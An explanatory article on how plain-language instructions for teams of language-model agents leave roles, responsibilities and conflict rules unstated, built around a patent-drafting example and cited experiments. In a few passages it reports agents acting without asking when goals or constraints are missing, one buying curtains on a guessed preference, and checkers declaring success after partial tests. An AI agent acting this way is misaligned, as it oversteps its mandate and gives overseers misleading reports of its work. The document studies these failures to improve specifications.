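# Unstated roles, responsibilities and conflict rules in plain-language instructions for teams of language-model agents

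## What a plain-language team description can leave open

A language-model agent is a large language model that works towards a goal in steps, choosing each step after it gets the result of the previous one. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building AI agents* lists three components of an agent: the model, the tools it uses to act (such as a web search, a file editor or a payment system), and the instructions that define how it should behave. Several agents working on one task form a team. Each agent usually has its own instructions and working memory, and the agents coordinate by sending each other text.

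According to *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026), evidence on whether teams beat a single agent is mixed and depends heavily on the task. Teams tend to help when the work splits into parts that can run in parallel. They can do worse when each step depends on the last, because messages take effort and coordination can fail. The way the team coordinates also matters, so somebody has to decide it.

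*AgentCoord* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2024) sorts the available frameworks for teams of language-model agents into those that take program code and those that take natural language. In the first kind, a programmer codes the division of tasks, the assignment of agents and the flow of messages. In the second, an author writes a team description, which explains in ordinary prose how the agents should work together, and the models interpret it.

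Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code can coordinate agents through code or through prose. In the workflows described in Anthropic's *Orchestrate subagents at scale with dynamic workflows*, a script decides which agent runs next. In the agent teams described in Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions*, the user describes the task and the teammates in plain language, and a lead agent decides turn by turn. An agent that divides the work and briefs the others is called an orchestrator. The two approaches overlap somewhat, because Claude writes the workflow script from the user's prose request. Claude must still fill any gaps in that request, but it does so once, in a script that the user can read before it runs.

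Plain-language instructions take no programming skill to write and can express exceptions and judgement that are awkward to code. According to *XFlow* (2026), coordination by prompt alone is flexible but leaves the team's commitments implicit. For example, one of Anthropic's sample prompts asks for three teammates to explore the design of a command-line tool, one on user experience, one on technical architecture and one as devil's advocate. The prompt gives each agent a role but includes no rule for handling a disagreement between the devil's advocate and the architect. Claude Code partly fills this gap by having a lead agent collect and synthesise the findings in every such team, but how the lead should weigh one teammate against another remains unspecified.

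### The patent application

Pan and colleagues, who interviewed eight people before building their own design tool, give an example of a team description that reads, in full: "Pharmaceutical Chemist, Patent Agent, and Clinical Research Scientist collaboratively drafting a patent application".

The description names three roles and a product. Pan and colleagues point out that it doesn't specify who takes the main responsibility for drafting or how the agents' opinions are integrated. A responsibility is a result that a particular agent must deliver or answer for, and the description assigns none. It also has no merging rule, which is a rule for combining several opinions into one. A third open question is who has the final say, meaning the power to approve the application and so end the work.

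Suppose the patent agent wants to claim a whole family of compounds, but the chemist objects that the company has made and tested only two. If the drafter decides which comments to adopt, the outcome depends on which of them is drafting. If the majority decides, the clinical research scientist breaks the tie. If all three must agree, they will probably narrow the claim until nobody objects, or keep discussing it until something stops them. All of these procedures count as "collaboratively drafting", but they produce different patents.

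### Ambiguity, underspecification and contradiction

A description can fail to settle such a point in two ways, and a third defect arises when it settles the point twice.

A team description is ambiguous when its wording can be read in more than one way. For example, "collaboratively drafting" can mean that all three agents write, or that one writes and the other two advise.

A team description is underspecified when it leaves out something the team has to settle before it can do the work. The patent description, for example, does not mention approval at all.

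Two or more instructions contradict each other if a situation can arise in which nobody could follow them all. For example, a description might say both "the patent agent decides when the application is finished" and "the application is finished only when all three agents approve it." The team can follow both instructions as long as the agents agree, but if the patent agent wants to stop and the chemist objects, the team must break one of them. The author may see many good runs before that happens.

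Recent papers differ on how ambiguity relates to underspecification. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (She, Liang and Kang, 2026) treats ambiguity as a property of language itself and underspecification as a property of how a request relates to its context, so the same request can be well specified in one setting and underspecified in another. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) defines underspecification as the absence of critical information, without which the task is unsolvable. It counts underspecification as a type of ambiguity, alongside semantic ambiguity, in which a request has several valid interpretations that each lead to a potentially complete answer. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead treats ambiguity and missing information as types of underspecification.

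For team descriptions, the narrow senses are more useful, with "ambiguity" referring to unclear wording and "underspecification" to what the description leaves out. An author can fix an ambiguous phrase by rewording it, but has to write a missing rule from scratch. She and colleagues' point about context still holds in the narrow sense, because an omission does no harm where the context already answers the question.

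Ambiguity and missing information also differ in how easily they are noticed, though the evidence is mixed. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) argues that ambiguity is usually easier to notice because the competing readings are present in the request, whereas missing information leaves no trace. That seems right for an author rereading a description, who can point to a vague word but not to an absent one. Agents, however, can find missing information easier to notice. Pu and colleagues took well-specified tasks and either deleted a piece of information or replaced it with a vague phrase such as "the file". The vague phrase often led agents to make confident, wrong assumptions, while deletion sometimes let them notice the gap and ask.

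Results from Huang and colleagues at first seem to contradict this. They ran 48 tasks in seven versions each, one complete and six with ambiguous or missing information, across 20 combinations of model and surrounding software, for 20,160 runs in all. Missing information lowered the success rate more than ambiguous information did, for goals, context and constraints alike. But nobody answered the agents' questions in these runs. Huang and colleagues then estimated the effect of answers by giving every run in which an agent asked a question the same system's average result on the complete task. On that estimate, missing goals became less harmful than ambiguous ones, and the gap between missing and ambiguous context narrowed. So missing information may well be worse than ambiguous information when agents cannot ask questions, but this is much less clear when they can. Both experiments concern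 tasks rather than rules for teamwork, so they apply to team descriptions only by analogy.

### Counting the procedures

A simple formal model, meant only as an illustration, can distinguish underspecified descriptions from contradictory ones. Let D be a team description and P(D) the set of procedures consistent with it, where a procedure determines what the team does in every possible situation. D is underspecified if the procedures in P(D) differ in ways the author cares about. D is contradictory if P(D) is empty because, in some situation, no action would satisfy every instruction.

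For the patent team, take only the three open questions and a few plausible answers to each. There are four drafting arrangements: the chemist, the patent agent or the scientist writes the whole text alone, or all three write, each taking some sections. There are three merging rules: whoever drafted the passage decides which comments to adopt, the majority decides, or the agents talk until all of them agree. And there are four possible holders of the final say, namely each of the three agents or the group as a whole. That gives

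4 × 3 × 4 = 48

procedures, all compatible with the one-line description. The number is a floor. Add the question of whether the advisers comment at the same time or in turn, and the question of whether they get one round of comments or several, and it becomes 192.

Each added sentence removes the procedures that would violate it. Sentences differ a great deal in how many they remove.

| Text added to the original description | Procedures left |
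|---|---|
| "Work closely together and respect one another's expertise." | 48 |
| "An agent that drafts the whole application may not hold the final say alone." | 39 |
| "The patent agent drafts the whole application." | 12 |
| "The patent agent drafts the whole application, and the clinical research scientist has the final say." | 3 |
| "The patent agent alone has the final say. The group as a whole has the final say." | 0 |

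The first addition sounds like guidance on teamwork but removes nothing from the set. Naming the drafter takes seven words and removes three quarters of the set. The last addition is a contradiction, so it empties the set no matter how well the rest of the description reads.

An ambiguous description has a separate set P(D) for each reading. If "collaboratively drafting" means that all three agents write, 12 of the 48 procedures remain. If it means that one writes and the others advise, the other 36 remain. Settling the reading still leaves much unstated. Under the second reading, for example, the author still has to specify which agent writes.

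Adding a sentence to a description can shrink P(D) or leave it unchanged, but never enlarge it. Additions can therefore specify what the description leaves unstated, but resolving a contradiction requires either deleting something or using a conflict rule, which settles what happens when agents or instructions disagree. A conflict rule changes what the clashing instructions require. For example, "if the two conflict, the group's decision counts" limits the patent agent's power to cases where the group has not ruled.

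In *Can LLMs help find Ambiguities in Protocol Specifications?*, Dang, Tan and colleagues (2026) apply a similar approach to the standards that govern 5G telephone networks. For each state a device can be in and each message that can arrive, they count the next states the text provides for. The case is well specified if there is exactly one, a "fork" if there are two or more, and a gap if there are none. Their set of next states is empty when the text does not cover the case. P(D) contains everything the text does not rule out, so it is empty when the text contradicts itself.

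Their results show that competent readers do interpret the same omission differently. Using a language model guided by this scheme, Dang and colleagues collected 197 suspected gaps and forks, of which experts accepted 185. Sixty produced observably different behaviour in two independent implementations of the standards. In one case, a legal message with one out-of-date session identifier ended one session on the first system and cut the device's entire connection on the second, though engineers wrote both systems and neither had broken the standard.

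Many differences within P(D) will not matter to anyone. Dang and colleagues set aside cases in which every admissible reading gives the same outcome. Pu and colleagues apply a similar test by running agents repeatedly on a task with information removed. They class the gap as outcome-critical if the agents always fail, divergent if the results vary, and benign if the agents reliably infer what is missing. Of 233 variants built from simulated office tasks, 146 were outcome-critical, 54 were divergent and only 15 were benign; the other 18 had become different, valid tasks. These proportions overstate the danger of an ordinary omission, because the method favours removing information that a model had judged important and hard to guess. The three classes still apply to team descriptions. For example, an author who does not mind whether the advisers comment together or in turn can leave that unsaid.

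### Why people leave these things out

*Evidence of Audience Design in Amnesia* summarises a well-replicated finding that speakers use shorter and simpler utterances when the listener shares their knowledge. When partners describe the same objects to each other over several rounds, their labels get shorter. Similarly, a manager who has worked with the same three specialists for years can say "draft the application together" and be understood.

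People also overestimate how much of their knowledge others share. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* recounts experiments by Keysar in which participants read conversations that ended in an ambiguous remark. Participants who had private information that made the remark sarcastic were more likely to think that the addressee would also recognize the sarcasm. A person describing a team can make a similar mistake. If they have always pictured the patent agent doing the writing, they will find it hard to notice that the description does not say so.

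Between people, the omission usually does little damage. *Specifications* (Stoica, Zaharia and colleagues, 2024) explains that people resolve ambiguity by asking questions, drawing on earlier experience of the task, and using what they know about the speaker. "Let's meet at the market hall at 7" doesn't say which stall, or whether 7 is morning or evening, but a friend knows the usual spot, knows that the speaker gets up late, and can always check. The paper treats prompts as specifications written in the same ambiguous medium, and warns that this hampers systems built from several agents in particular, because nobody can define what the whole system will do without knowing what each component should do.

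Members of a practised team also share what psychologists call a mental model, which, according to the review *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, can cover roles, expectations and dependencies, and teams that share one perform better. *Teams in Transition* describes the resulting implicit coordination, in which members anticipate what is needed without an explicit request. People can also rely on custom and law. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) points out that human contracts work despite their many gaps because they carry implied terms. A worker whose contract does not mention vases still knows not to smash one, and a court can supply the missing term if a dispute arises.

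The patent description may be complete for a team of three human professionals. Patent agents draft patent applications for a living, someone at the company signs them off, and anyone in doubt can ask. Three language-model agents have none of this, so by She and colleagues' test the same sentence is well specified for the professionals but underspecified for the models.

Agents have some of this background. A model trained on human writing has presumably learned that patent agents draft patents, which would make some of the 48 procedures far more likely than others. But that is a custom of the trade in general, not of the author's own firm. Agents have even less shared context. Anthropic explains that in Claude Code's agent teams, a new teammate loads the project's files and receives a brief from the lead, but does not receive the lead's conversation with the user. A preference that the user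 mentioned to the lead reaches the teammate only if it is in the brief or the files.

The remaining option is to ask, but agents do not reliably do so. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* notes that a model can assume a value for something it never asked about and answer confidently. The finished work may not show that this happened. When Huang and colleagues removed the constraints on a task or made them vague, the completion rate fell by only 2.1 percentage points, while the share of runs that respected the constraints fell by 73.0 points. Similarly, an author who looks only at the finished patent application could find it complete and fluent and miss that the wrong agent approved it.

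## Choosing what to state and what to leave to the agents

An agent that reaches a gap in its instructions can guess silently, state an assumption and carry on, or ask. Suppose the clinical research scientist in the patent team finishes its comments, and the description does not mention approval. The scientist might treat its own sign-off as enough and close the task. It might close the task but note at the top of the application that it assumed nobody else had to approve. Or it might stop and ask the user. The first two lead to the same application, but the note gives the author a chance to notice a wrong assumption. Asking can prevent the mistake, but it interrupts the user and delays the work.

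For each gap they notice while writing, the author can state the point, leave it open, or tell the agents to ask. The author can usually leave the gap open if every plausible answer would suit them. If the answers differ in a way that matters and the author already knows which one they want, they can add a sentence to the description saying so. Telling the agents to ask makes sense when the answer matters but depends on something the author can learn only once the work is under way. For example, the patent agent may find an older patent that covers half of the compound family. Whether to narrow the claim or dispute the older patent is a business decision that the author can hardly make before knowing the search results.

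Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, define what a question is worth:

value of asking = E[ max_y E(U(y) | answer) ] − max_y E(U(y))

Here y is something the agent could produce, and U(y) is its worth to the user. The first term is the best expected result once the agent has the answer, averaged over the answers it might get. The second is the best expected result with the information the agent already has. Suppose the agent thinks there is a 60% chance that the author wants the wide claim and a 40% chance that they want the narrow one, and that the right claim is worth 1 and the wrong one 0. Acting now has an expected value of at most 0.6, and acting on the answer yields 1, so the question is worth 0.4. A question about whether the advisers should comment together or in turn is worth nothing if both ways lead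 to the same application. The agent should ask when the question's value exceeds the burden of interrupting somebody.

An assistant can ask useful questions without asking many. Pranav M R and colleagues trained one on this principle to ask about details missing from requests for pictures. In 456 sessions with 76 people, participants matched a reference image more closely with the trained assistant than with the untrained one, and they answered fewer questions.

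The same calculation applies to the author, except that adding a sentence now usually takes less effort than dealing with an interruption later. An author who knows the answer should therefore write it down, especially because the agents may never ask.

### Why writing everything down does not work

People already tend to tell an AI more than they would tell a human colleague. In *Compass vs Railway Tracks*, Petridis, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 16 professionals with long experience of AI tools to describe a project lasting several months, once for a human colleague and once for an AI. The briefs for the AI averaged 346 words, against 175 for the human. The additions included output templates, lists of approved sources, and rules about when to stop and check in. Participants expected the AI to follow the letter of the brief and to "steamroll" ahead when it should have paused. Some also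 gave the AI explicit permission to explore, which they never wrote for a human because they took it for granted. Petridis and colleagues did not run any of the briefs, so the study shows what experienced users think an AI needs but does not test whether the extra words help.

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) tested that directly in *What Prompts Don't Say*. For each of three tasks (explaining code, advising on trips and writing product descriptions), they collected 20 plausible requirements from existing prompts, a model's suggestions about what could go wrong, and errors in earlier outputs. They kept a requirement only if at least one of three human annotators considered it important. Each of the main test prompts stated only 10 of its task's 20 requirements. Scripts and a checking model then recorded how often the outputs met each requirement, stated or not.

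Models guessed unstated requirements fairly well, meeting them at least 98% of the time in 41.1% of cases. Still, leaving a requirement out lowered accuracy by 22.6% on average, and success on unstated requirements varied more than twice as much from one prompt to another. Models reliably guessed 70.7% of the requirements about format but only 22.9% of the conditional ones, which apply only in certain situations, such as a warning about bad weather. A conflict rule is also conditional, since it applies only when somebody disagrees, so models probably guess it badly too.

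Agents that guess an unstated requirement correctly may also stop doing so when the underlying model changes. Yang and colleagues compared successive versions of GPT-4o and of Llama 3. After an update, accuracy fell by more than 20% on 5.9% of unstated requirements, almost twice the share among stated ones. When the prompt did not ask for skimmable text, one update made GPT-4o 48% less likely to produce it.

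Models follow each requirement less reliably when a prompt states many of them, which weakens the apparent case for stating more. In tests by Yang and colleagues, models met a requirement 98.7% of the time on average when it was the only one stated. With 19 requirements, GPT-4o met each one 85.0% of the time on average, and the smaller Llama 3.3 met each one 79.7% of the time. If the failures were independent, which they probably are not, a rate of 85.0% would mean that fewer than 5% of outputs met all 19. Some requirements conflicted, such as making product descriptions easy to skim while following other formatting rules. Models also missed requirements that had no obvious conflict with others. Yang and colleagues then used a search procedure to choose which requirements to state to Llama 3.3. Accuracy rose by 3.8% on average, while the prompts shrank by more than 40%.

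These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones can probably handle longer lists. But even with better models, an author who tries to write everything down cannot list a requirement that has not occurred to them, and each added sentence may contradict an earlier one. The author therefore has to choose what to state, and it makes sense to leave out the points that agents get right anyway.

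Having a team helps somewhat, because the author can divide the list of rules among the agents. The rules on claim language can go only to the patent agent, and the rules on reporting test data only to the chemist. But rules about how the agents deal with each other have to reach everyone they concern.

### What current agents do with a gap

The full results of Huang and colleagues' AM-Bench experiment show which kinds of gap do the most damage when nobody answers questions. The goal is the result the user wants, the context covers the inputs, sources and tools for producing it, and the constraints are the permitted actions, access limits and approval rules. In a file-counting task, for example, the ambiguous goal was a suitable summary instead of an exact line count, and the instruction with a missing goal named the file but not what to produce.

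| Information given to the agent | Finished the task | Kept the constraints | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| Constraints ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% |
| Constraints missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

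An agent without a goal usually fails to finish, so the author can see that something is wrong, but an agent with missing constraints gives no such warning. The zero in the last row is somewhat harsh, because the scoring holds agents to rules they had no way of knowing and the test environments deliberately put forbidden tools within reach. Huang and colleagues advise users to state permitted operations and data access first, then the required result, then the inputs, because agents rarely ask about constraints. In a team description, who has the final say and the limits of each role work like constraints, so they would come first under this advice.

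Open-ended work has a similar problem. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) studied three research agents, which search the literature and write long answers with citations. They removed a question's scope, blurred its technical terms, removed the user's preferences, or did all three, and sorted the responses into "ask", "assume" and "unaware". When they did all three, GPT-5.4 asked for clarification in 12.6% to 18.1% of runs, depending on the set of questions, while DR Tulu and Tongyi DeepResearch never exceeded 2.0%. Across the three agents, between 48.0% and 92.8% of runs showed no sign that the agent had noticed anything missing. The agents had not been told that a question might be incomplete, which probably kept the rates of asking low.

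One question was about an inhaled drug for bleeding after tonsil surgery. When the question left out the surgery, DR Tulu wrote mostly about bleeding in the lungs, and its score against the original question fell from 0.83 to 0.42. In another question, removing the words "moderate-to-severe" before the name of a skin disease left the score at 1.0. Across the study, citations supported the claims about as well after the omissions as before, so checking the references would not have exposed the wrong topic.

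Runs with a stated assumption lost more quality than unaware runs in three of the four conditions, but this does not show that stating assumptions is harmful. Wen and colleagues suggest that agents may notice a gap mainly when it is large, and that a large gap hurts the answer whatever the agent does next. A stated assumption can still help the instructions' author find the gap, but the author should not treat it as a sign that the answer is right.

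*Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) went further and replaced the entire task with "xxxx" in 400 half-finished jobs from simulations of household chores, science experiments and an online shop. The agent could either act or ask a question. GPT-5.6 Sol acted in 81.3% of its responses in the household, 36.7% in the science experiments and 94.6% in the shop. Acting without asking was not necessarily a failure, because the earlier steps remained visible and some actions, such as gathering information, suit many tasks.

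The agents' behavior in the shop is harder to excuse. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted in 960 of its 1,000 responses there, and in 920 of those it acknowledged that the requirements were missing. A judge model found that all 920 actions depended on those requirements. Another model, Qwen3.5-Plus, once noted that it had no stated goal, took its own earlier click on grey curtains as a sign that the user wanted grey, and bought them.

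### Telling the agents to ask

The agents in the "xxxx" experiment were allowed to ask questions but mostly did not. A direct instruction to ask may not be enough either. In an earlier version of the study, Liu and colleagues told agents to ask if the task was unclear, and GPT-5.4 did so in only about 7% of cases. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because the meaning of a garbled task like "cool bread countertop" is easy to guess.

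Wording has some effect on how often an agent asks for missing information and how much the answers help. Pu and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 incomplete tasks, a way to question a simulated user, and different notes about that user. With no note, the agent asked 186 questions over 300 runs, and the answers raised its average progress score by 23.3 points. When the note described a user sitting alongside, waiting to answer, and told the agent not to guess, it asked 266 questions and gained 25.6 points. When the note described a busy executive whom the agent should interrupt only to avoid a factual failure, it asked 124 questions and gained 16.7 points. Compared with giving no note, encouraging questions increased the gain only slightly, while discouraging them reduced it by more than a quarter.

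A general instruction such as "ask if anything is unclear" also relies on the agent noticing that something is unclear, which the research agents mostly failed to do. Naming the situation seems safer. If the instruction is "Ask the user before claiming any compound that the company has not tested", the patent agent knows when to stop, even if it sees nothing odd about the wide claim.

The author can also limit what agents may ask about. A prompt in *Clarify the User or Verify the World?* (2026) allows one concise question about what the user intends and rules out questions about data that the agent could retrieve with its tools. Under that rule, an agent on the patent team could not ask the user how many compounds the company has tested if the laboratory records are in the project files. The limit of one question at a time is also useful, because Pu and colleagues found that the most common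 fault in agents' questions was bundling several into one.

### Testing a gap by repeating the run

An author who is unsure whether a gap matters can test it with repeated runs. Pu and colleagues do this to classify gaps as outcome-critical, divergent or benign. They record the end state of each run, which is the list of checkpoints it passed or failed. A gap counts as benign only if at least one run succeeds and all the end states are the same. If every run fails in the same way, a judge model checks whether the shortened text has become a different, valid task.

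To use this on a team description, the author first needs a substitute for the checkpoints. Two drafts of a patent application will never match word for word, so before the first run the author should write down the few facts about the result that matter to them. The author then runs the unchanged description several times on the same job and notes those facts each time. If the facts differ between runs, or are the same every time but wrong, the description needs another sentence. Wrong results may be harder to spot when they are consistent. If the facts are the same every time and the author is happy with them, the gap can stay.

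The job has to be one that could expose the gap. If the company had tested every compound in the family, the chemist would have no reason to object to the wide claim, and it would hardly matter who had the final say. The job with two tested compounds is a better test. Suppose that six runs of the original one-line description turn out like this (the results are invented):

| Run | Advisers commented | Who closed the work | Main claim covers |
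|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | together | patent agent | whole family |
| 2 | in turn | patent agent | whole family |
| 3 | together | all three agents | two tested compounds |
| 4 | in turn | chemist | two tested compounds |
| 5 | in turn | all three agents | two tested compounds |
| 6 | together | patent agent | whole family |

Both versions of the claim appear under both ways of commenting, so nothing here suggests that the author needs a rule about commenting. The claim always varies with who closed the work, so that gap is divergent, and the author should state who has the final say. Something else could have caused the pattern, so it is useful to run the team again with that sentence added. If the claim still varies, the author has found a gap, but not the one that caused the variation.

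A small number of runs can easily miss variation in how the agents fill a gap. Suppose they fill it one way with probability p and another way otherwise. The chance that n independent runs all look the same is pⁿ + (1 − p)ⁿ. If the less common way turns up in one run out of five, three runs will miss the difference 52% of the time, five runs 33% and ten runs 11%. Ten runs of a whole team can be expensive, so it is reasonable to test only the gaps where a wrong guess would cause serious problems and the author cannot predict what the agents will do. Because a model update can change unstated behaviour, even a gap that was harmless before is worth testing again after an update.

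### What changes when there are several agents

The experiments described so far each used a single model or agent. They show how an agent handles a gap in its own instructions, so applying them to a team takes some extrapolation. There are at least two reasons to expect teams to do worse.

Agents may fill the same gap in different ways. If the description does not specify which file holds the current draft, a single agent can safely pick any file as long as it keeps using it, but three agents can pick three files and edit three versions. By the formula above, if each agent independently picks the likelier of two options 80% of the time, all three agree only 52% of the time. Agents that run on the same model will probably agree more often than that, although their different roles may lead them to different choices. For example, a patent agent and a chemist could each reasonably think that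 drafting is their job.

An author can leave a point open if any answer would do, unless the agents have to act on the same answer. In that case, the author should state one, even without a preference. This applies to file names, the meaning of "final", the format for comments, and many other details that an author would rightly leave out of a prompt for one agent.

Some evidence suggests that such mismatches are common. Lin, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *AgentAsk*, examined 824 logs from teams of agents and classified the errors that arose when one agent passed work to another. Of these errors, 29.1% involved missing details and 27.3% involved terms or references that the agents understood differently. They then added a small model that inspects each handover and decides whether to ask a question, which agent to ask and how to phrase it. This raised accuracy modestly, by up to 4.69%, and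 added less than 10% to time and cost.

A single agent with a question can only ask its user, but an agent in a team may ask another agent that doesn't know the answer either. If the clinical research scientist asks the patent agent, "Who approves the application?", the patent agent has the same one-line description and can only guess. The scientist may then treat that guess as a rule.

Some models are prone to accepting a poor reply. In *Beyond Perfect Teammates*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built 1,000 tasks in which a main agent has to gather facts from colleagues who each hold private records. In one version, a colleague's first reply is plausible but off target, such as reporting a clearance for April when the task concerns March. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 98.7% of the tasks with reliable colleagues but 45.8% with the off-target reply, and in more than half of the off-target cases it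 never asked again. Claude Opus 5 fell only from 96.7% to 90.7%. The colleagues in these tasks had the right information and would give it if the main agent followed up, but in an underspecified team, there may be no agent who has it.

The team description should therefore specify where questions go. *MAC* (2025), a framework for conversational systems with several agents, treats it as an open design question which agent should ask the user, and when. For three agents, a simple arrangement is probably enough: "Ask the chemist about test results. Send questions about what the company wants to the patent agent, who asks the user. If you do not know the answer to a colleague's question, reply that you do not know." Sending questions through one agent saves the user from answering the same question three times. The description should then tell the patent agent to pass each answer on to both colleagues.

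## Assigning the drafting, the checking and the limits of each role

The job title "patent agent" names a kind of expertise. A language model given this title will probably write like a patent professional, but the title doesn't specify what to deliver, when to stop, or what to do with a paragraph that the chemist wrote.

Giving an agent a job title doesn't reliably make it an expert either. *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (2026) describes earlier findings as mixed. Some studies suggest that assigned roles improve reasoning, but another found that a persona in a model's standing instructions did not reliably improve its factual answers.

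At best, a title gives an agent a role. The author still has to state the agent's responsibility and its permission to change shared work. For the patent team, an author might settle them like this:

| Agent | Role | Responsibility | May change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patent agent | Drafter | A complete application | The application |
| Chemist | Checker of the chemistry | A list of claims that the test data do not support | Its own comments |
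| Clinical research scientist | Checker of the medical uses | A list of statements about treatment that lack evidence | Its own comments |

Responsibility and permission do not always go together. The chemist is responsible for the test data but can't correct a wrong figure in the application, so the description should also require the patent agent to reply to every comment. Conversely, if all three agents may edit the abstract but none has to write it, each can leave it to the others.

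In *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) studied 1,062 runs in which the coding tools Codex, Claude Code and Kimi Code could start several agents at once. In one run, Kimi Code had to rebuild a software package and gave five agents the parsers, the utilities, the documentation, the example environments and a mock client. It assigned the core module to no one, and the finished package passed none of the official tests. Only 16 of the 804 coordination failures they identified involved work without an owner, so the problem seems rare. It is also easy to check for. Whoever writes the instructions, or the orchestrator, can list every part of the result, including the assembly of the parts, and write exactly one agent's name beside each.

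### The four-part brief

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system*, published in June 2025, describes a product in which a lead agent divides a research question among subagents that it starts and briefs. According to Anthropic, each subagent needs an objective, an output format, guidance on which tools and sources to use, and clear task boundaries.

In an early version, the lead agent could send short instructions such as "research the semiconductor shortage". One subagent then explored the 2021 shortage of car chips, while two others both investigated supply chains in 2025. Anthropic reports that without detailed briefs, agents duplicated work, left gaps or failed to find necessary information. Specifying a time period in the objective would have kept the first subagent from researching 2021, and task boundaries would have kept the other two from covering the same ground.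 Guidance on sources helps an agent find information it would otherwise miss, and a common output format makes the findings easier to combine.

This advice comes from Anthropic's experience with its own product, and the company does not report how much the longer briefs helped. Li and colleagues offer some independent support, since they traced 23 failures to incomplete briefs.

Anthropic also had to limit the number of agents and tool calls, because early versions started as many as 50 subagents for simple questions. The lead agent's instructions now suggest one agent with 3 to 10 tool calls for simple fact-finding, and two to four subagents with 10 to 15 calls each for a direct comparison. An author can include similar limits in the task boundaries.

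The author has to know what a good application contains to brief the patent agent properly. In *PatentAgentBench*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested agents on eight kinds of patent work, including drafting an application from a disclosure, the inventor's account of the invention. An application has claims, which define what the patent would protect, and a specification, which describes the invention. Patent experts developed the scoring criteria, which cover whether the claims and the specification agree, whether the draft keeps the invention's essential features, and whether it adds unsupported content. The agents' drafts generally had the right structure but lacked meaningful protection through dependent claims. A dependent claim narrows an earlier claim and gives the applicant a fallback if the broader one fails. An author who knows about this weakness can ask for dependent claims in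 the brief.

Suppose the original brief was "Patent agent: work with the chemist and the clinical research scientist on the patent application." In Anthropic's form, it could become:

| Part | Brief for the patent agent |
|---|---|
| Objective | Draft a complete patent application for the compounds in the chemist's disclosure. Write one broad main claim, a dependent claim for each tested compound, and a dependent claim for each intended medical use. |
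| Output format | Write one file called "application", with the title, abstract, specification and numbered claims in that order. In a separate file, list the passage of the disclosure that supports each claim. |
| Tools and sources | Take the chemistry from the disclosure and the laboratory records. Search the patent database for older patents on similar compounds. Do not add test results from any other source. |
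| Task boundaries | Only you edit "application". Ask the chemist about test results, and do not judge the data yourself. Make at most 30 database searches. Hand over the draft for checking once every claim has a supporting passage. |

The rules for weighing conflicting comments and approving the application belong in the part of the team description that all three agents receive.

### Briefing the agent that checks

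A checker needs a different brief from a drafter. According to Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems*, a checker needs the finished work, clear success criteria and the tools to test it, but it doesn't need to know how the work was produced. The most significant failure, which Anthropic calls the early victory problem, is that the checker runs one or two tests, sees them pass and declares success. Anthropic recommends concrete criteria, several test scenarios, inputs that should fail, and an explicit instruction to complete the whole check.

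A chemist told only to "check the chemistry in the application" could declare success too early. A safer brief would be: "For every claim, give the number of the laboratory record that supports it. If a claim covers a family of compounds, look for members that the company has not tested and list them. Check all the claims before you report. Do not edit the application." Like a test that should fail, the search for untested members makes the chemist look for evidence against the claim.

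The chemist may do better without the drafter's notes. Cognition has a second agent review the pull requests (proposed changes to shared code) written by its coding agent, Devin. Yan (2026), in *Multi-Agents*, reports that the reviewer finds an average of two bugs per pull request, about 58% of them severe, and that the method works best when the two agents start with no shared context. Yan suggests that a reviewer without the original instructions has to reason backwards from the code and is freer to question it. Devin then uses its knowledge of the user's instructions to filter the reviewer's findings. Cognition sells both agents, and the post does not compare this reviewer with one that had the full context. Still, an author can easily try this by giving the chemist only the application and the laboratory records, and letting the patent agent, which knows what the company wants, reply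 to the comments.

### Permission to change shared work

Anthropic's subagents mostly search and report, so the four-part brief they receive has no separate section for permissions. But agents that edit the same files need to know which of them owns each file.

*Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* tested what happens when nobody assigns that ownership. Teams of one to five agents, all running on the same model (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5.2), had to write 20 small Python functions, each in its own file. In some versions of the task, 18 of the functions were independent of each other, while in others 10 or 16 formed a chain in which each function depended on the one before.

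In the first experiment, a program assigned the tasks before the run. Each agent received a list of its own tasks and an instruction not to claim anyone else's. An agent working alone received the whole chain of tasks. In the second experiment, the agents chose their own tasks and messaged each other about it.

| Median result | Tasks assigned in advance | Tasks chosen by the agents |
|---|---|---|
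| Speed compared with one agent | 1.36 times | 0.88 times |
| Failed tests | 4 | 19 |
| Slowest agent's delay in a round | 2.64 seconds | 1.42 seconds |

Teams that chose their own tasks were typically slower than one agent working alone. Their members edited the same file at the same time, overwrote files a teammate had written in an earlier round, and attempted functions whose dependencies were not ready. The teams with assigned tasks had none of these conflicts. In one run where agents chose their own tasks, three claimed the same function in the first round. One planned to round numbers to two decimal places and another to three.

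The table probably overstates the performance of the teams that chose their own tasks, because the experimenters repeated runs that took too long, and all 91 repeats were for these teams. However, the assigned teams benefited from a program with exact information about which functions depended on which. An author who assigns tasks in prose has to work out these dependencies.

Three rules could have prevented these conflicts. Every file needs one owner, so that agents don't edit it simultaneously. Ownership has to continue after the owner has finished, so that other agents don't replace the file. Each task needs a starting condition, so that agents don't work out of order. For one agent in the experiment, the instruction could read: "Your tasks are 4, 9 and 15. Edit only the files for those tasks, even if another file looks wrong or unfinished. If a colleague's file needs a change, send the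 owner a message. Start a task only when the tasks it depends on are done."

The patent team needs fewer instructions: "Only the patent agent edits the application. The other two send comments with paragraph numbers, starting when the patent agent says a draft is ready."

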